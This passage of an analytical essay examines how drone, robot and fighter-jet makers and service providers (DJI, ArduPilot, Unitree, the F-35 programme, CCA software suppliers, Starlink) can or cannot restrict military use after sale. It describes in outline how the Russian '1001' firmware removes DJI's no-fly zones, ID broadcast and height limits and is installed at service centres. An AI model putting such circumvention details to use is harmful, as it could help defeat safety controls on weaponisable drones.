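The best-known limit is geofencing. The drone compares its GPS position with a stored map and will not take off in or enter a forbidden area, while the app on the pilot's phone or controller shows a warning. Fortune (2015) described a version that let users with a verified DJI account unlock some of these areas. According to VICE's *DJI Has the Power to Control Where Drones Can Fly*, the forbidden areas included prisons, military bases and large parts of Washington. In 2017 DJI also closed much of Iraq and Syria to its drones, apparently because the Islamic State group was using them in attacks.

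In flight, DJI's recent drones also broadcast their serial number, their position and the pilot's position, which a DJI receiver called AeroScope can record, as *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) explains. The broadcast includes an identifier that DJI has confirmed is tied to the pilot's account. DJI sold AeroScope as a safety product, but an enemy on a battlefield could use it to find the pilot.

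| Limit | Effect | Where it operated | What DJI could do after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zones | The drone refuses to take off or enter | Map and position check in the drone, warnings in the app, unlocking through a DJI account | Add or remove zones on drones whose users download the new map |
| Height limit | The drone stops climbing at 500 metres | The drone's firmware | Change the limit in an update |
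| Identification broadcast | Nearby receivers can locate the drone and its pilot | The drone's firmware and radio | Change the broadcast in an update |
| Activation | A new drone needs setting up online before normal use | The app and DJI's servers | In principle, decline to activate a new drone |

Most of these limits operated inside the drone, which was in the soldier's possession. DJI used code signing to protect the limits. According to ASIS International's *Flight Path Compromised*, Gabriel Gonzalez of IOActive, a security company that tested a DJI drone, said the firmware was encrypted and signed and that DJI's drones were "not an easy target".

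### Ukraine's request and the halt in sales

In March 2022, three weeks into the Russian invasion, Ukraine's vice prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked DJI to block every drone bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. He also asked for a map of all DJI products working in Ukraine. In his letter, printed in full in DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine's request to block Russians* (2022), he wrote that Russian forces were using DJI products to guide missiles and had a version of AeroScope with a range of up to 50 kilometres.

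DJI replied that it did not have the location data Fedorov wanted, because it receives flight data only if users choose to send it. It also said nobody could turn off the identification broadcast. It offered to place a geofence over the whole of Ukraine if the government formally asked, but warned that this would affect every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's. The geofence would also not work on a drone until its user connected to the internet and downloaded it.

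DJI said it could not deactivate individual drones, the South China Morning Post reported. Adam Lisberg, a DJI spokesman, said the company could not tell drones apart by where they were registered. He also admitted that a determined person could evade geofencing, according to Tom's Guide's *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*.

DJI had reason to play down its power over customers' drones, since drones that the manufacturer can switch off are harder to sell. It might have been able to write an update that blocked particular serial numbers, but Russian soldiers could have avoided installing it by keeping their drones offline. They could also already buy ways around the existing limits, and VICE noted that one of the more popular sellers was based in Russia. As early as 2017, the company Coptersafe was selling modifications that removed DJI's height limit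 and no-fly zones for about $350 each, according to The Verge Today.

On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Lisberg said it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat, and that the decision was not a statement about any country (Gordon, 2022). The BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine* reports that DJI's stated policy already ruled out selling drones for military use, repairing drones it knew an army was using, or helping anyone adapt them for war.

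The suspension applied to DJI's own sales but could not stop resellers elsewhere. Both armies kept getting the drones through third parties and reprogramming them to bypass the restrictions, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Human Rights Watch published an image, posted by a Russian military-linked channel in August 2024, of someone attaching a munition to a hovering DJI Mavic.

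### The "1001" firmware

The best-documented altered firmware is "1001", made by the Russian volunteer group Russian Hackers for the Front. The group opened a Telegram channel in July 2023 and a few weeks later released the first version of the firmware for the Mavic 3, a small folding quadcopter that both armies use. By mid-2025 the firmware had reached version 53 and covered several other DJI models.

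The firmware turns off the identification broadcast, so AeroScope no longer detects the drone. It also removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and lets the drone fly without GPS, which protects it from false navigation signals. Shakirov adds in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that nobody can reverse the change once the firmware is installed. The Record reports that the firmware also allows larger batteries.

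These changes make the drone harder to find and jam, and let it fly where its pilot wants. None of them adds a weapon, and a soldier can hang a grenade from a Mavic that still runs DJI's software.

Soldiers cannot download "1001" themselves. They take the drone to a service centre, where a technician installs the firmware from a laptop supplied by the group. These laptops, called terminals, get new versions from the group's server. Shakirov thinks the group chose this system to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, though there are occasional reports of leaked copies.

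The group had more than 400 centres by August 2024, in Russian regions and near the front. It has also published running totals of altered drones:

| Date | Claimed total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000 | DroneXL |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | Shakirov |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | Shakirov |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | Shakirov |
| 2026 | More than 400,000 | Robotics Press |

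Nobody outside the group can check these numbers. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, doubted the first one (DroneXL, 2024), but Shakirov finds them plausible. An increase of 100,000 between August 2024 and March 2025 is about 500 drones a day, or one or two at each centre. The newest total is the least reliable because it comes from Russian military bloggers, by way of Bendett and Robotics Press's *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*. It may also include drones altered with other firmware. Even if the real numbers are half as large, Russian volunteers have removed DJI's limits on an industrial scale. The totals count conversions, so they do not show how many of the drones are still flying.

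### An attack on the firmware's distributor

In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into the group's servers. They put a false message on the terminals at the service centres and then shut the servers down. The group told the centres to disconnect their terminals, which stopped the centres from converting drones.

The attackers could have done more harm by replacing the firmware itself, which may be possible for anyone who controls the server that distributes it. They could then have put a backdoor into every drone that a technician converted afterwards. The group first said this was extremely unlikely, and later said it had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. This account comes from the group itself, which had good reason to reassure its users, but nobody has reported converted drones misbehaving as a result of the attack.

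Shakirov estimated that the pause would delay 500 to 560 conversions a day. The Record later reported that the attack had disabled the systems only briefly, so the total loss was probably small compared with the number of drones the group says it has converted. Other altered firmware was available. Neither Shakirov nor The Record describes any effect on drones that already had "1001", and those drones would not need the server in order to fly.

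Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov thinks a Ukrainian intelligence agency is a reasonable guess, partly because of an earlier case. In February 2024 an attack stopped users of another Russian project, COS, from updating their drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence agency and a volunteer group, the IT Army of Ukraine, both took credit.

Russian units could now fly where they liked without DJI's permission, but they relied on a volunteer group's server and laptops and had to trust the group to be honest. Shakirov concludes that such altered firmware creates "new dependencies and vulnerabilities". Unlike DJI, the group was on the soldiers' side, but it was small and its servers were an obvious target. A soldier would find it hard to tell whether the group had added something of its own to the code.

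Some Ukrainian engineers are trying to replace DJI's drones instead of their firmware. *Mavic vs Slavic* (Stanovych, 2026) describes a reconnaissance quadcopter called Slavic, which the Ukrainian company Vyriy Industries developed as an alternative to Chinese commercial models. Units that switch to it will depend on Vyriy for updates. But Vyriy is subject to Ukrainian law and wants the army's business, so the army should find it much easier to get a limit changed.

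### What DJI's updates could undo

DJI has repeatedly fixed flaws that people use to get around its limits. In August 2017 DroneLife reported a firmware update meant to stop hackers from evading the geofence. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security announced flaws in four models, including the Mavic 3. Some of these let the researchers override security measures or change a drone's serial number, according to DroneDJ. DJI fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings.

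A few months later, "1001" appeared for the Mavic 3. Its developers may have found a different flaw or worked on drones with older software. Either way, an update protects only the drones that install it, and an army that wants to keep altered firmware has no reason to install one. DJI can make the next model harder to alter, but it cannot restore the limits on a drone whose owner keeps it offline.

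Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to alter. The American security company OnDefend tested two of them, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, from October 2025 to mid-March 2026. It could not hack, jailbreak or tamper with either drone, according to Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI*. Every attempt to modify the controllers' firmware also failed, according to PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026). OnDefend found ten flaws and rated them all low risk.

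DJI asked for the test while it was fighting American restrictions on its products, so it had a lot to gain from a good result. However, OnDefend bought the Air 3S from a shop without telling DJI. OnDefend's statement, which DJI published, limits the findings to "the window of testing" and recommends further tests of firmware and updates. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a penetration tester's critical review of DJI's published audits, also emphasises a written disclaimer by OnDefend about its work. Five months of failed attempts by one company are good evidence that an amateur would fail, but weaker evidence about a wartime group that can work on the same model for years.

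DJI has voluntarily given up much of its geofencing. According to the company, it changed the system in Europe in 2024, and on 13 January 2025 it began turning its no-fly zones in the United States into warnings that pilots can ignore. DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing. It also said the old system had delayed emergency services because some users had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to approve the flight.

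DJI now says geofencing was always a tool for education and not enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that, by default, its drones would not take off or fly in restricted places. Blocking takeoff enforces a rule, even if the drone's owner can apply for an exception.

### ArduPilot, which has no lock

ArduPilot is free flight-control software that volunteers around the world maintain. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones running ArduPilot to attack air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spider's Web. According to *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025), President Zelensky reportedly suggested that the drones had destroyed up to 40 bombers, while American officials counted about 20 hit, of which 10 were wrecked.

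Two of ArduPilot's creators were astonished. Jason Short, who said he had only wanted to make flying robots, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." Chris Anderson wrote that the software had been "launched from my basement 18 years ago", according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

ArduPilot had opposed this kind of use for years. Its developers promise in the project's code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) not to knowingly support arming vehicles that run the software. The project can reject code that breaks this rule and ban its author. It has since instructed AI coding assistants that contribute to the project never to generate code that supports weapons.

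These rules bind only people who contribute to the project, so an army can copy the code, add whatever it likes and never contact the developers. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on the project's forum, a member of the development team wrote that the developers could do little except refuse to support or advertise military uses, and acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. Another participant pointed out that dropping a bag of flour in a hobby contest requires the same calculation as dropping a bomb.

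Amanda Brock, head of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, defended the lack of restrictions. She told Hamill that open-source licences let anyone use software for any purpose, and that any limits are a matter for lawmakers. She said Russia could use ArduPilot as freely as Ukraine.

ArduPilot's developers and DJI both opposed military use, but armies used both products. DJI's lock mainly changed how much work this took and whom the soldiers depended on. A unit with its own copy of ArduPilot doesn't need a workaround or a volunteer group's server, and nobody can take that copy away. It does need engineers who understand the code. If it installs new versions without checking them, it depends on the project's volunteers much as a "1001" user depends on the Russian developers.

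### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

In October 2022 six robotics organisations promised not to arm their general-purpose walking robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. In their open letter, printed in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to the existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

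Unitree already knew that it had little control over its robots after selling them. Two months earlier, a robot closely resembling its Go1 had appeared with a rocket launcher at an arms fair in Moscow. Unitree said it did not support military uses and could not trace the robot, and it blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

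Armed Unitree robots continued to appear after the pledge. US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a Go2 firing an automatic rifle, and that July a college in Chongqing held a military exercise with two Unitree robot dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher. The research company Kharon collected these cases. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W more recently took part in joint military drills in Mongolia.

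Unitree said in August 2025 that third parties had made all the military modifications, ThreatBeat reported. This may be true, since Kharon could not establish how the Chinese military got its robots. But Kharon found that at least eight universities that had bought from Unitree held licences for secret defence work. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree promised to review its customers' plans, that it had bought its Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, according to NDTV's *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into $9 Billion*.

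A technical block on weapons would be hard to design, because a robot made to carry loads cannot easily distinguish a rifle from a toolbox of the same weight, and a soldier can fire the rifle through a separate radio that never connects to the robot's software. Unitree had left itself hidden access to the Go1 and could have tried to disable armed robots remotely, but there is no public sign that it did. Disabling the Chinese army's robots would have been dangerous for a Chinese company.

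### Whether locks still deter unskilled users

Defenders of locks can still argue that they stop people who lack an army's resources, but once one skilled group breaks a lock, everyone it supplies benefits. If altered firmware cost $1 million to develop and was installed on 250,000 drones, it would cost $4 per drone, plus a technician's time. Someone working alone would have to pay the full $1 million, unless a seller offered a finished product, as Coptersafe did in 2017 for about $350.

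How well a lock works against unskilled users depends on whether skilled users share their work. The "1001" group has tried not to share its work with civilians, so the lock remains partly effective outside the war. The group's developers also need time to support each new model, so DJI can delay even a well-organised army.

But many attacks never trigger the manufacturer's limits. A person can attach a small explosive to a drone and fly it low, outside any no-fly zone, without altering the firmware. In the United States, even a pilot who enters one of DJI's former no-fly zones may now get only a warning. There also seems to be no public measurement of whether the 2017 zone over Iraq and Syria reduced attacks there.

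The drone's identification broadcast is probably more useful against an unskilled attacker than the limits on flight. It does not prevent an attack, but police with a receiver can use it to locate the pilot, who may not know that the drone is transmitting or how to stop it.

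## The F-35 and the state that keeps its software

The F-35 is a stealth fighter with a pilot, not a robot, but it is the best-documented weapon whose buyers do not control its code. Soldiers who install altered firmware on a DJI drone can keep flying it without DJI's help, whereas a foreign air force that buys F-35s still needs the United States for new software, data about enemy radars and spare parts.

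The American company Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, and 20 countries have joined the programme. Britain is one of eight partner nations, but the United States has by far the most influence and has ordered about 80% of the aircraft, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025). Britain's policy is to have "freedom of action", the ability to use its F-35s whenever and wherever it chooses.

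### What a foreign owner depends on

Before a mission, crews load the jet with a mission data file, a library that its computers use to recognise threats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* explains that these files help the aircraft tell friend from foe. When the jet picks up a radar signal that matches the entry for an enemy missile battery, the pilot can avoid or jam it. If the file has no entry for a new enemy radar, the pilot may get no useful warning.

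Staff at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida write and test the files for America's allies. The allies pay the full cost, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. In one laboratory, 40 British and 20 Australian personnel work with 30 Americans. In another, 8 Italians and 7 Norwegians work with 35 Americans. A third, with 40 Americans and no foreign staff listed, serves all the other countries, which would include the Netherlands. A new American squadron, also at Eglin, took over the work in May 2026, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

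Some allies have learned to do much of this work. Aronson reports in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* that Italy completed a mission data file on its own, though as a member of the American complex. Richard Knighton, then head of the Royal Air Force, said in Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* that the jet's fighting capability in Europe and the Indo-Pacific depended on the specialists in Florida.

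The maintenance network, ODIN, is gradually replacing an older one called ALIS. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, explain that the network orders parts and that crews also use it to load mission plans, including a route based on the positions of enemy air defences and the jet's own stealth. After the flight, crews use it to download what the sensors recorded. Software updates come through the same network.

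Owners have little control over spare parts either. Maria Eagle (2025), a British defence minister, told Parliament in *F-35 Aircraft* that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney run a worldwide pool of parts and decide where each one goes. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed because of export controls, and owners have to send them to approved facilities for repair.

| Dependence | What the owner would lose | When it would matter | How sure this is |
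|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and repairs | Replacements for worn or broken parts | Once local stocks ran low, perhaps within weeks or months | Almost certain to ground jets, but the timing is a guess |
| ODIN network | Mission planning, parts ordering and the usual route for updates | From the first missions after the cut | Planning would clearly suffer, but crews might find ways to keep flying |
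| Mission data | New entries for enemy radars and weapons | When the enemy changed its equipment, possibly within days in a war | The timing depends on the enemy |
| Software updates | Corrected faults and support for new weapons and sensors | Over months or years | Fairly sure, because the jet keeps the software it has |

These timings are inferences from how the jet works. Trevithick and Rogoway write that an isolated fleet would "quickly start to become unusable", but they don't say how many days or months that would take. No country appears to have lost American support for F-35s it was already flying, so the estimates are untested. The best evidence that parts would run short early is that the US military struggles to get enough for its own F-35s, even in peacetime.

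A small difference in how fast parts fail would greatly change how many jets could still fly. Suppose an air force has 40 working jets when its stocks of spare parts run out, and then loses the use of 10% of the remaining jets each month. It would have about 21 left after six months and 11 after a year. If it lost 20% a month, it would have about 10 after six months and 3 after a year. Taking parts from grounded jets would slow the decline, and combat would speed it up.

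### The kill-switch dispute of 2025 and 2026

In early March 2025 the Trump administration cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers then revived an old rumour that the United States could disable exported F-35s remotely. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, told *Público* that an ally that had been predictable for decades might now limit the aircraft's use, maintenance or supply of parts. Canada, which had ordered 88 F-35s, said a few days later that it was considering alternatives. "You're not just buying an airplane, you're buying a relationship with the United States," Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional defence specialist, said in the Fortune article *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025).

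The Pentagon's F-35 programme office answered on 18 March: "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin mostly relied on statements from its customers. Switzerland's defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics. Belgium's defence chief said more cautiously that his country had "no indication" that remote control was possible. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* also quotes the Czech defence ministry as saying that nobody could interfere with the aircraft remotely.

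No evidence of a kill switch has appeared. But an owner without the source code cannot confirm that there is none, so the customers' statements carry less weight. The United States has a reason not to build one, because an enemy who discovered it might be able to use it against American jets.

The question came up again in January 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about reports of a kill switch. The defence minister Lord Coaker (2026) replied in *F-35 Aircraft* that Britain had "Operational Sovereignty/Freedom of Action" and could fly its F-35s when and where it chose, but he neither confirmed nor denied the reports.

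Trevithick and Rogoway accept that there is no evidence of a kill switch, but argue that the United States doesn't need one because it could hobble a foreign fleet by withholding support. The programme office said it was committed to giving every owner full support, but that promise would not bind a government that wanted to change the policy. A kill switch could ground a fleet on the first day of a war, whereas an owner that lost support could fight for a while with the spare parts and mission data it already had.

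Some British experts think mutual dependence makes a cut-off unlikely. The UK Defence Journal's *Experts warn UK faces software dependency risks with F-35s* cites one who said the programme would not work properly if any partner pulled out, so limiting parts of it was in nobody's interest, including America's. European factories make some of the jet's parts, and cutting off an ally would also frighten other buyers of American weapons.

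Turkey's experience weakens this argument. Turkish companies had been major suppliers to the F-35 programme for years when the United States expelled Turkey in 2019, mainly because it had bought Russian air defence missiles. The United States refused to deliver jets that Turkey had already paid for and moved the Turkish companies' work elsewhere. The case shows that the United States will accept some disruption to punish a partner, but it does not show how long an isolated fleet would last, because Turkey had no F-35s in service at home.

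Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, considers the F-35 only a small part of the problem. Many European air forces also rely on the United States for satellite intelligence, long-range communications, targeting and munitions. A country that replaced the F-35 but still relied on the United States for the rest would gain little freedom to fight without American help. Bronk estimates in RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025) that full independence would probably take "a decade of vast investment".

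### The claim that an F-35 can be "jailbroken"

On a Dutch podcast published in February 2026, the interviewer asked Gijs Tuinman, the Netherlands' State Secretary for Defence, whether Europeans could change the F-35's software without American consent. He said that an F-35 could be jailbroken "just like an iPhone" and added, "I won't say more about it", according to a translation in Thubron's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that it can run unapproved software.

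Tuinman did not say whether anyone had tried to jailbreak the F-35, which of the jet's computers he meant or what the altered software would do. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that Tuinman may have been speaking figuratively about something the Netherlands could attempt in an emergency. He might also have seen a classified assessment, since defence officials have access to information that outside experts lack.

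Two members of the Dutch parliament, Boon and Wilders, called the remark extremely stupid and asked the government to explain it. Tuinman's successor, Boswijk (2026), replied on 17 March in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* that Tuinman had been discussing a very unlikely and undesirable situation and had not called for breaking the F-35 agreements. Another member asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible, whether the contracts allowed it and whether the government would do it. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, Boswijk (2026) gave all three questions the same general reply, which answered none of them.

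Tuinman's remark is weak evidence that a jailbreak is possible. Boswijk's silence is not evidence against Tuinman's claim, because the government had diplomatic reasons to avoid the subject whether or not it was true.

### What an owner would need to change the jet's software

An owner could try to obtain the source code or bypass the protections on the finished software. The F-35 has more than 8 million lines of code, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026). That is about 90 times as much as the original mission software on Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. The Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to any of the F-35's code.

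The security expert Ken Munro thinks the comparison with an iPhone is misleading. Thousands of people can buy an iPhone and look for flaws, and some can make money from what they find, but private researchers cannot buy an F-35. Anyone is therefore unlikely to publish a way to unlock the jet. This objection applies less to a government, because the Dutch air force has the jets in its hangars and can examine them for years. It would still have to do the work largely alone, without the community of hackers that helps people unlock phones and DJI drones.

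Even if engineers got the jet to accept new software, they would still have to make it work with the engine, sensors and weapons, and test it without help from the aircraft's designers. Every F-35 except Israel's version relies on a US-based test force. A mistake could kill the pilot and destroy an aircraft worth more than $80 million, a far greater loss than the cheap quadcopter an army may lose through a mistake in altered drone firmware.

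A more modest aim would be to get the jet to accept mission data written by its owner, without changing the flight software. Britain, Australia, Italy and Norway all have people with experience of this work. But the laboratories are in Florida, so the owners would need new ones at home, as well as their own intelligence on enemy radars. This would probably be easier than rewriting the flight software, and it would deal with one of the more urgent dependencies.

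Neither approach would produce spare parts. Trevithick points out that a jailbreak could lead Lockheed Martin to sue and the United States to stop supplying parts, if it had not already, and the altered jets would soon be grounded. An owner would therefore have reason to try a jailbreak only when it had little American support left to lose, and by then it would have little time to finish the work. Users of DJI drones, by contrast, can buy spare parts or whole new drones from resellers.

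Tuinman also made the more defensible claim that even without updates, the F-35 in its present state was better than other fighters. That may be true for some time, but only if parts keep arriving and the mission data stays reasonably current.

### Israel's exception and Britain's demand

Israel is the only buyer known to have negotiated substantial control over its F-35s. It may install its own software, operate the jets outside ALIS and ODIN, and carry out major maintenance itself. It also has a specially equipped test aircraft, so it can test changes at home. Israel obtained by agreement much of what a country would hope to gain by jailbreaking the jet.

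But Israel is not fully independent. It can modify only certain elements of the aircraft and still needs parts from abroad, although Trevithick and Rogoway say it seems to have additional sources for them. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists Israel among the countries that pay for mission data work in Florida, which suggests that it has used American help with mission data too.

Britain sought more control over the jet before it committed to buying it. In 2006 its defence procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. Britain stayed in the programme after receiving American assurances. It was the only country besides the United States in the top tier of development partners, and the British company BAE Systems wrote parts of the source code. The Aviationist therefore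 ranks Britain and Israel as the foreign owners closest to having access to the code, but notes that public statements about who can see it conflict.

Writing part of a program does not give a country the right to change the rest, or even its own part. Lockheed Martin cites the British weapons added to the jet as proof that Britain can upgrade its fleet. But Britain has to compete with other customers for a place in the upgrade schedule, and the air power researcher Sophy Antrobus told the UK Defence Journal that its smaller orders push it "further down the pile" in Washington. Britain therefore seems to be free to decide when and where its jets fly, but to have much less say over what their software can do.

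### Combat drones with replaceable mission software

Even the US government doesn't fully control the F-35, because Lockheed Martin kept important rights to the technical data needed to maintain it. The US Air Force wants to avoid this with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It buys their mission software separately from the aircraft.

As on the Little Bird, the flight-control software is separate from the mission software, which here decides how to carry out a task such as intercepting an enemy aircraft. The two communicate through a government-owned standard called A-GRA. Any company can write mission software to this standard, so the Air Force should be able to replace one company's software with another's without redesigning the drone. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to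 CCA open architecture* (2026) said this showed that the service was not "locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

General Atomics, a drone maker, demonstrated such a change in February 2025 on its MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that it uses for tests. The Avenger flew with government-supplied mission software, then switched in mid-air to software from another company, Shield AI. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* reports that the switch took place over a satellite connection. TWZ's *MQ-20 Avenger Tests ‘Hivemind’ AI In Orange Flag Exercise* reports that, according to Shield AI, getting the government's software to work on the Avenger took about three weeks. In another test that year, Shield AI's software took over in flight and flew a mission similar to the one the government's software had just flown, according to General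 Atomics' *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down*.

By February 2026 the new drones were flying with other companies' software too. General Atomics had flown its YFQ-42A with software from Collins Aerospace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Later that month, Shield AI's software completed test tasks on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Anduril's own software then took over and repeated them on the same flight, according to the company's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026).

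The contracts encourage further competition. In June 2026 the Air Force chose six companies that may supply mission software over the next six years, and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to develop theirs first. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Shield AI has since reported that its software obeyed orders from an F-22 fighter pilot and, in a separate test, flew several of the drones together, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

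The flight tests are good evidence that the software can be replaced, although most of the details come from companies with products to sell. They are weaker evidence that the Air Force could replace it without a supplier's consent. Engineers from Anduril and Shield AI worked closely together for months to prepare the February 2026 flight. An aircraft manufacturer in a dispute with the Air Force might be much less helpful, and once the Air Force has a main supplier, the other companies may stop updating their software.

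The arrangement also leaves the flight-control software with the aircraft's manufacturer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and that General Atomics' test flights stopped for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. Having several suppliers of mission software is little help if the fault is in the flight-control software. The licences may also not let the Air Force alter a company's code, in which case it could only replace the product, not repair it.

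Replaceable software makes it harder for a supplier to restrict how an armed force uses its drones. The Pentagon came to fear such restrictions from the AI company Anthropic. If one company's mission software blocked certain attacks, the Air Force could load another company's. A restriction would be harder to avoid if it were in the flight-control software or if every supplier adopted it. Switching programs over a satellite link also gives attackers another target, since anyone who could forge the command might be able to choose which software controlled the drone.

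A foreign buyer does not automatically get the same freedom, because the US government owns A-GRA. Germany may get more control by combining an American aircraft with European software. In March 2026, Airbus was preparing two Valkyrie drones, made by the American company Kratos, to fly later that year with Airbus's own mission system (Airbus, 2026). If the German air force used them, it would not need American permission to change the European software, but it might still need American parts to keep the drones flying.

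## Starlink and the power to cut a robot's connection

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Ukraine's forces use it to talk to one another and to control many of their drones. SpaceX neither makes nor owns those drones, but it can stop them immediately by refusing to carry their signals, whereas withholding support for the F-35 takes longer to have an effect.

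### How a satellite link becomes an off switch

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box. A robot carrying one can send video and receive commands by satellite, so its operator can be hundreds of kilometres away. Crews of drone boats use the link to steer and to identify targets on video, as Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). Starlink has also helped Ukraine use ground robots, drones that carry supplies and some attack drones, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's short-range drones mostly use ordinary radio or optical fibre and don't need Starlink.

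Starlink serves a terminal only if its account is valid and it is in a permitted area. Since early 2026, terminals in Ukraine have also had to stay below a permitted speed. SpaceX can change any of these conditions in its own systems, without touching the robot or its software, so code signing and encryption don't protect the owner from being cut off. Closing an account cuts off one terminal, while closing an area cuts off every terminal in it. A speed limit cuts off fast aircraft but leaves soldiers' internet and slow ground robots connected.

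### Crimea, Kherson and the list of approved terminals

Accounts of Starlink in Ukraine often run together three events from 2022 and early 2026. A fourth began in October 2026.

| Event | Who decided | Who asked | What stopped working | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, September 2022 | Musk | Ukraine asked for coverage and he refused | Drone boats approaching the Russian fleet | Whether the limit was already in place |
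| Kherson, about 30 September 2022 | Musk, according to three people | No outside request has come to light | At least 100 terminals, along with drones and artillery that relied on them | SpaceX calls the report inaccurate |
| Approved terminals, early 2026 | Ukraine's government, with SpaceX | Ukraine | Unregistered terminals, including those of Russian troops | How much this changed the fighting |
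| Starshield speed limit, from October 2026 | Musk or someone in the White House | Unknown | Links to drones flying faster than about 160 km/h | Who gave the order |

The Crimean story first appeared in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast (Snopes, 2023), and that Ukraine's explosive drone boats then lost their signal and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, where the Russian fleet was at anchor, because that would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

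Isaacson then said he had been wrong to think Musk made the decision on the night of the attack. His correction relies on what Musk told him, so it doesn't independently confirm Musk's version. *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, says SpaceX introduced limits around Crimea that autumn, at about the time Ukraine was attempting larger attacks on the naval bases. The boats failed in either case, but refusing to extend a service is different from withdrawing one an army is already using.

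Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut SpaceX's Starlink coverage around Kherson while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the region. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which carries the Reuters investigation, says reconnaissance drones went dark and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the outage, although Ukraine later took the town.

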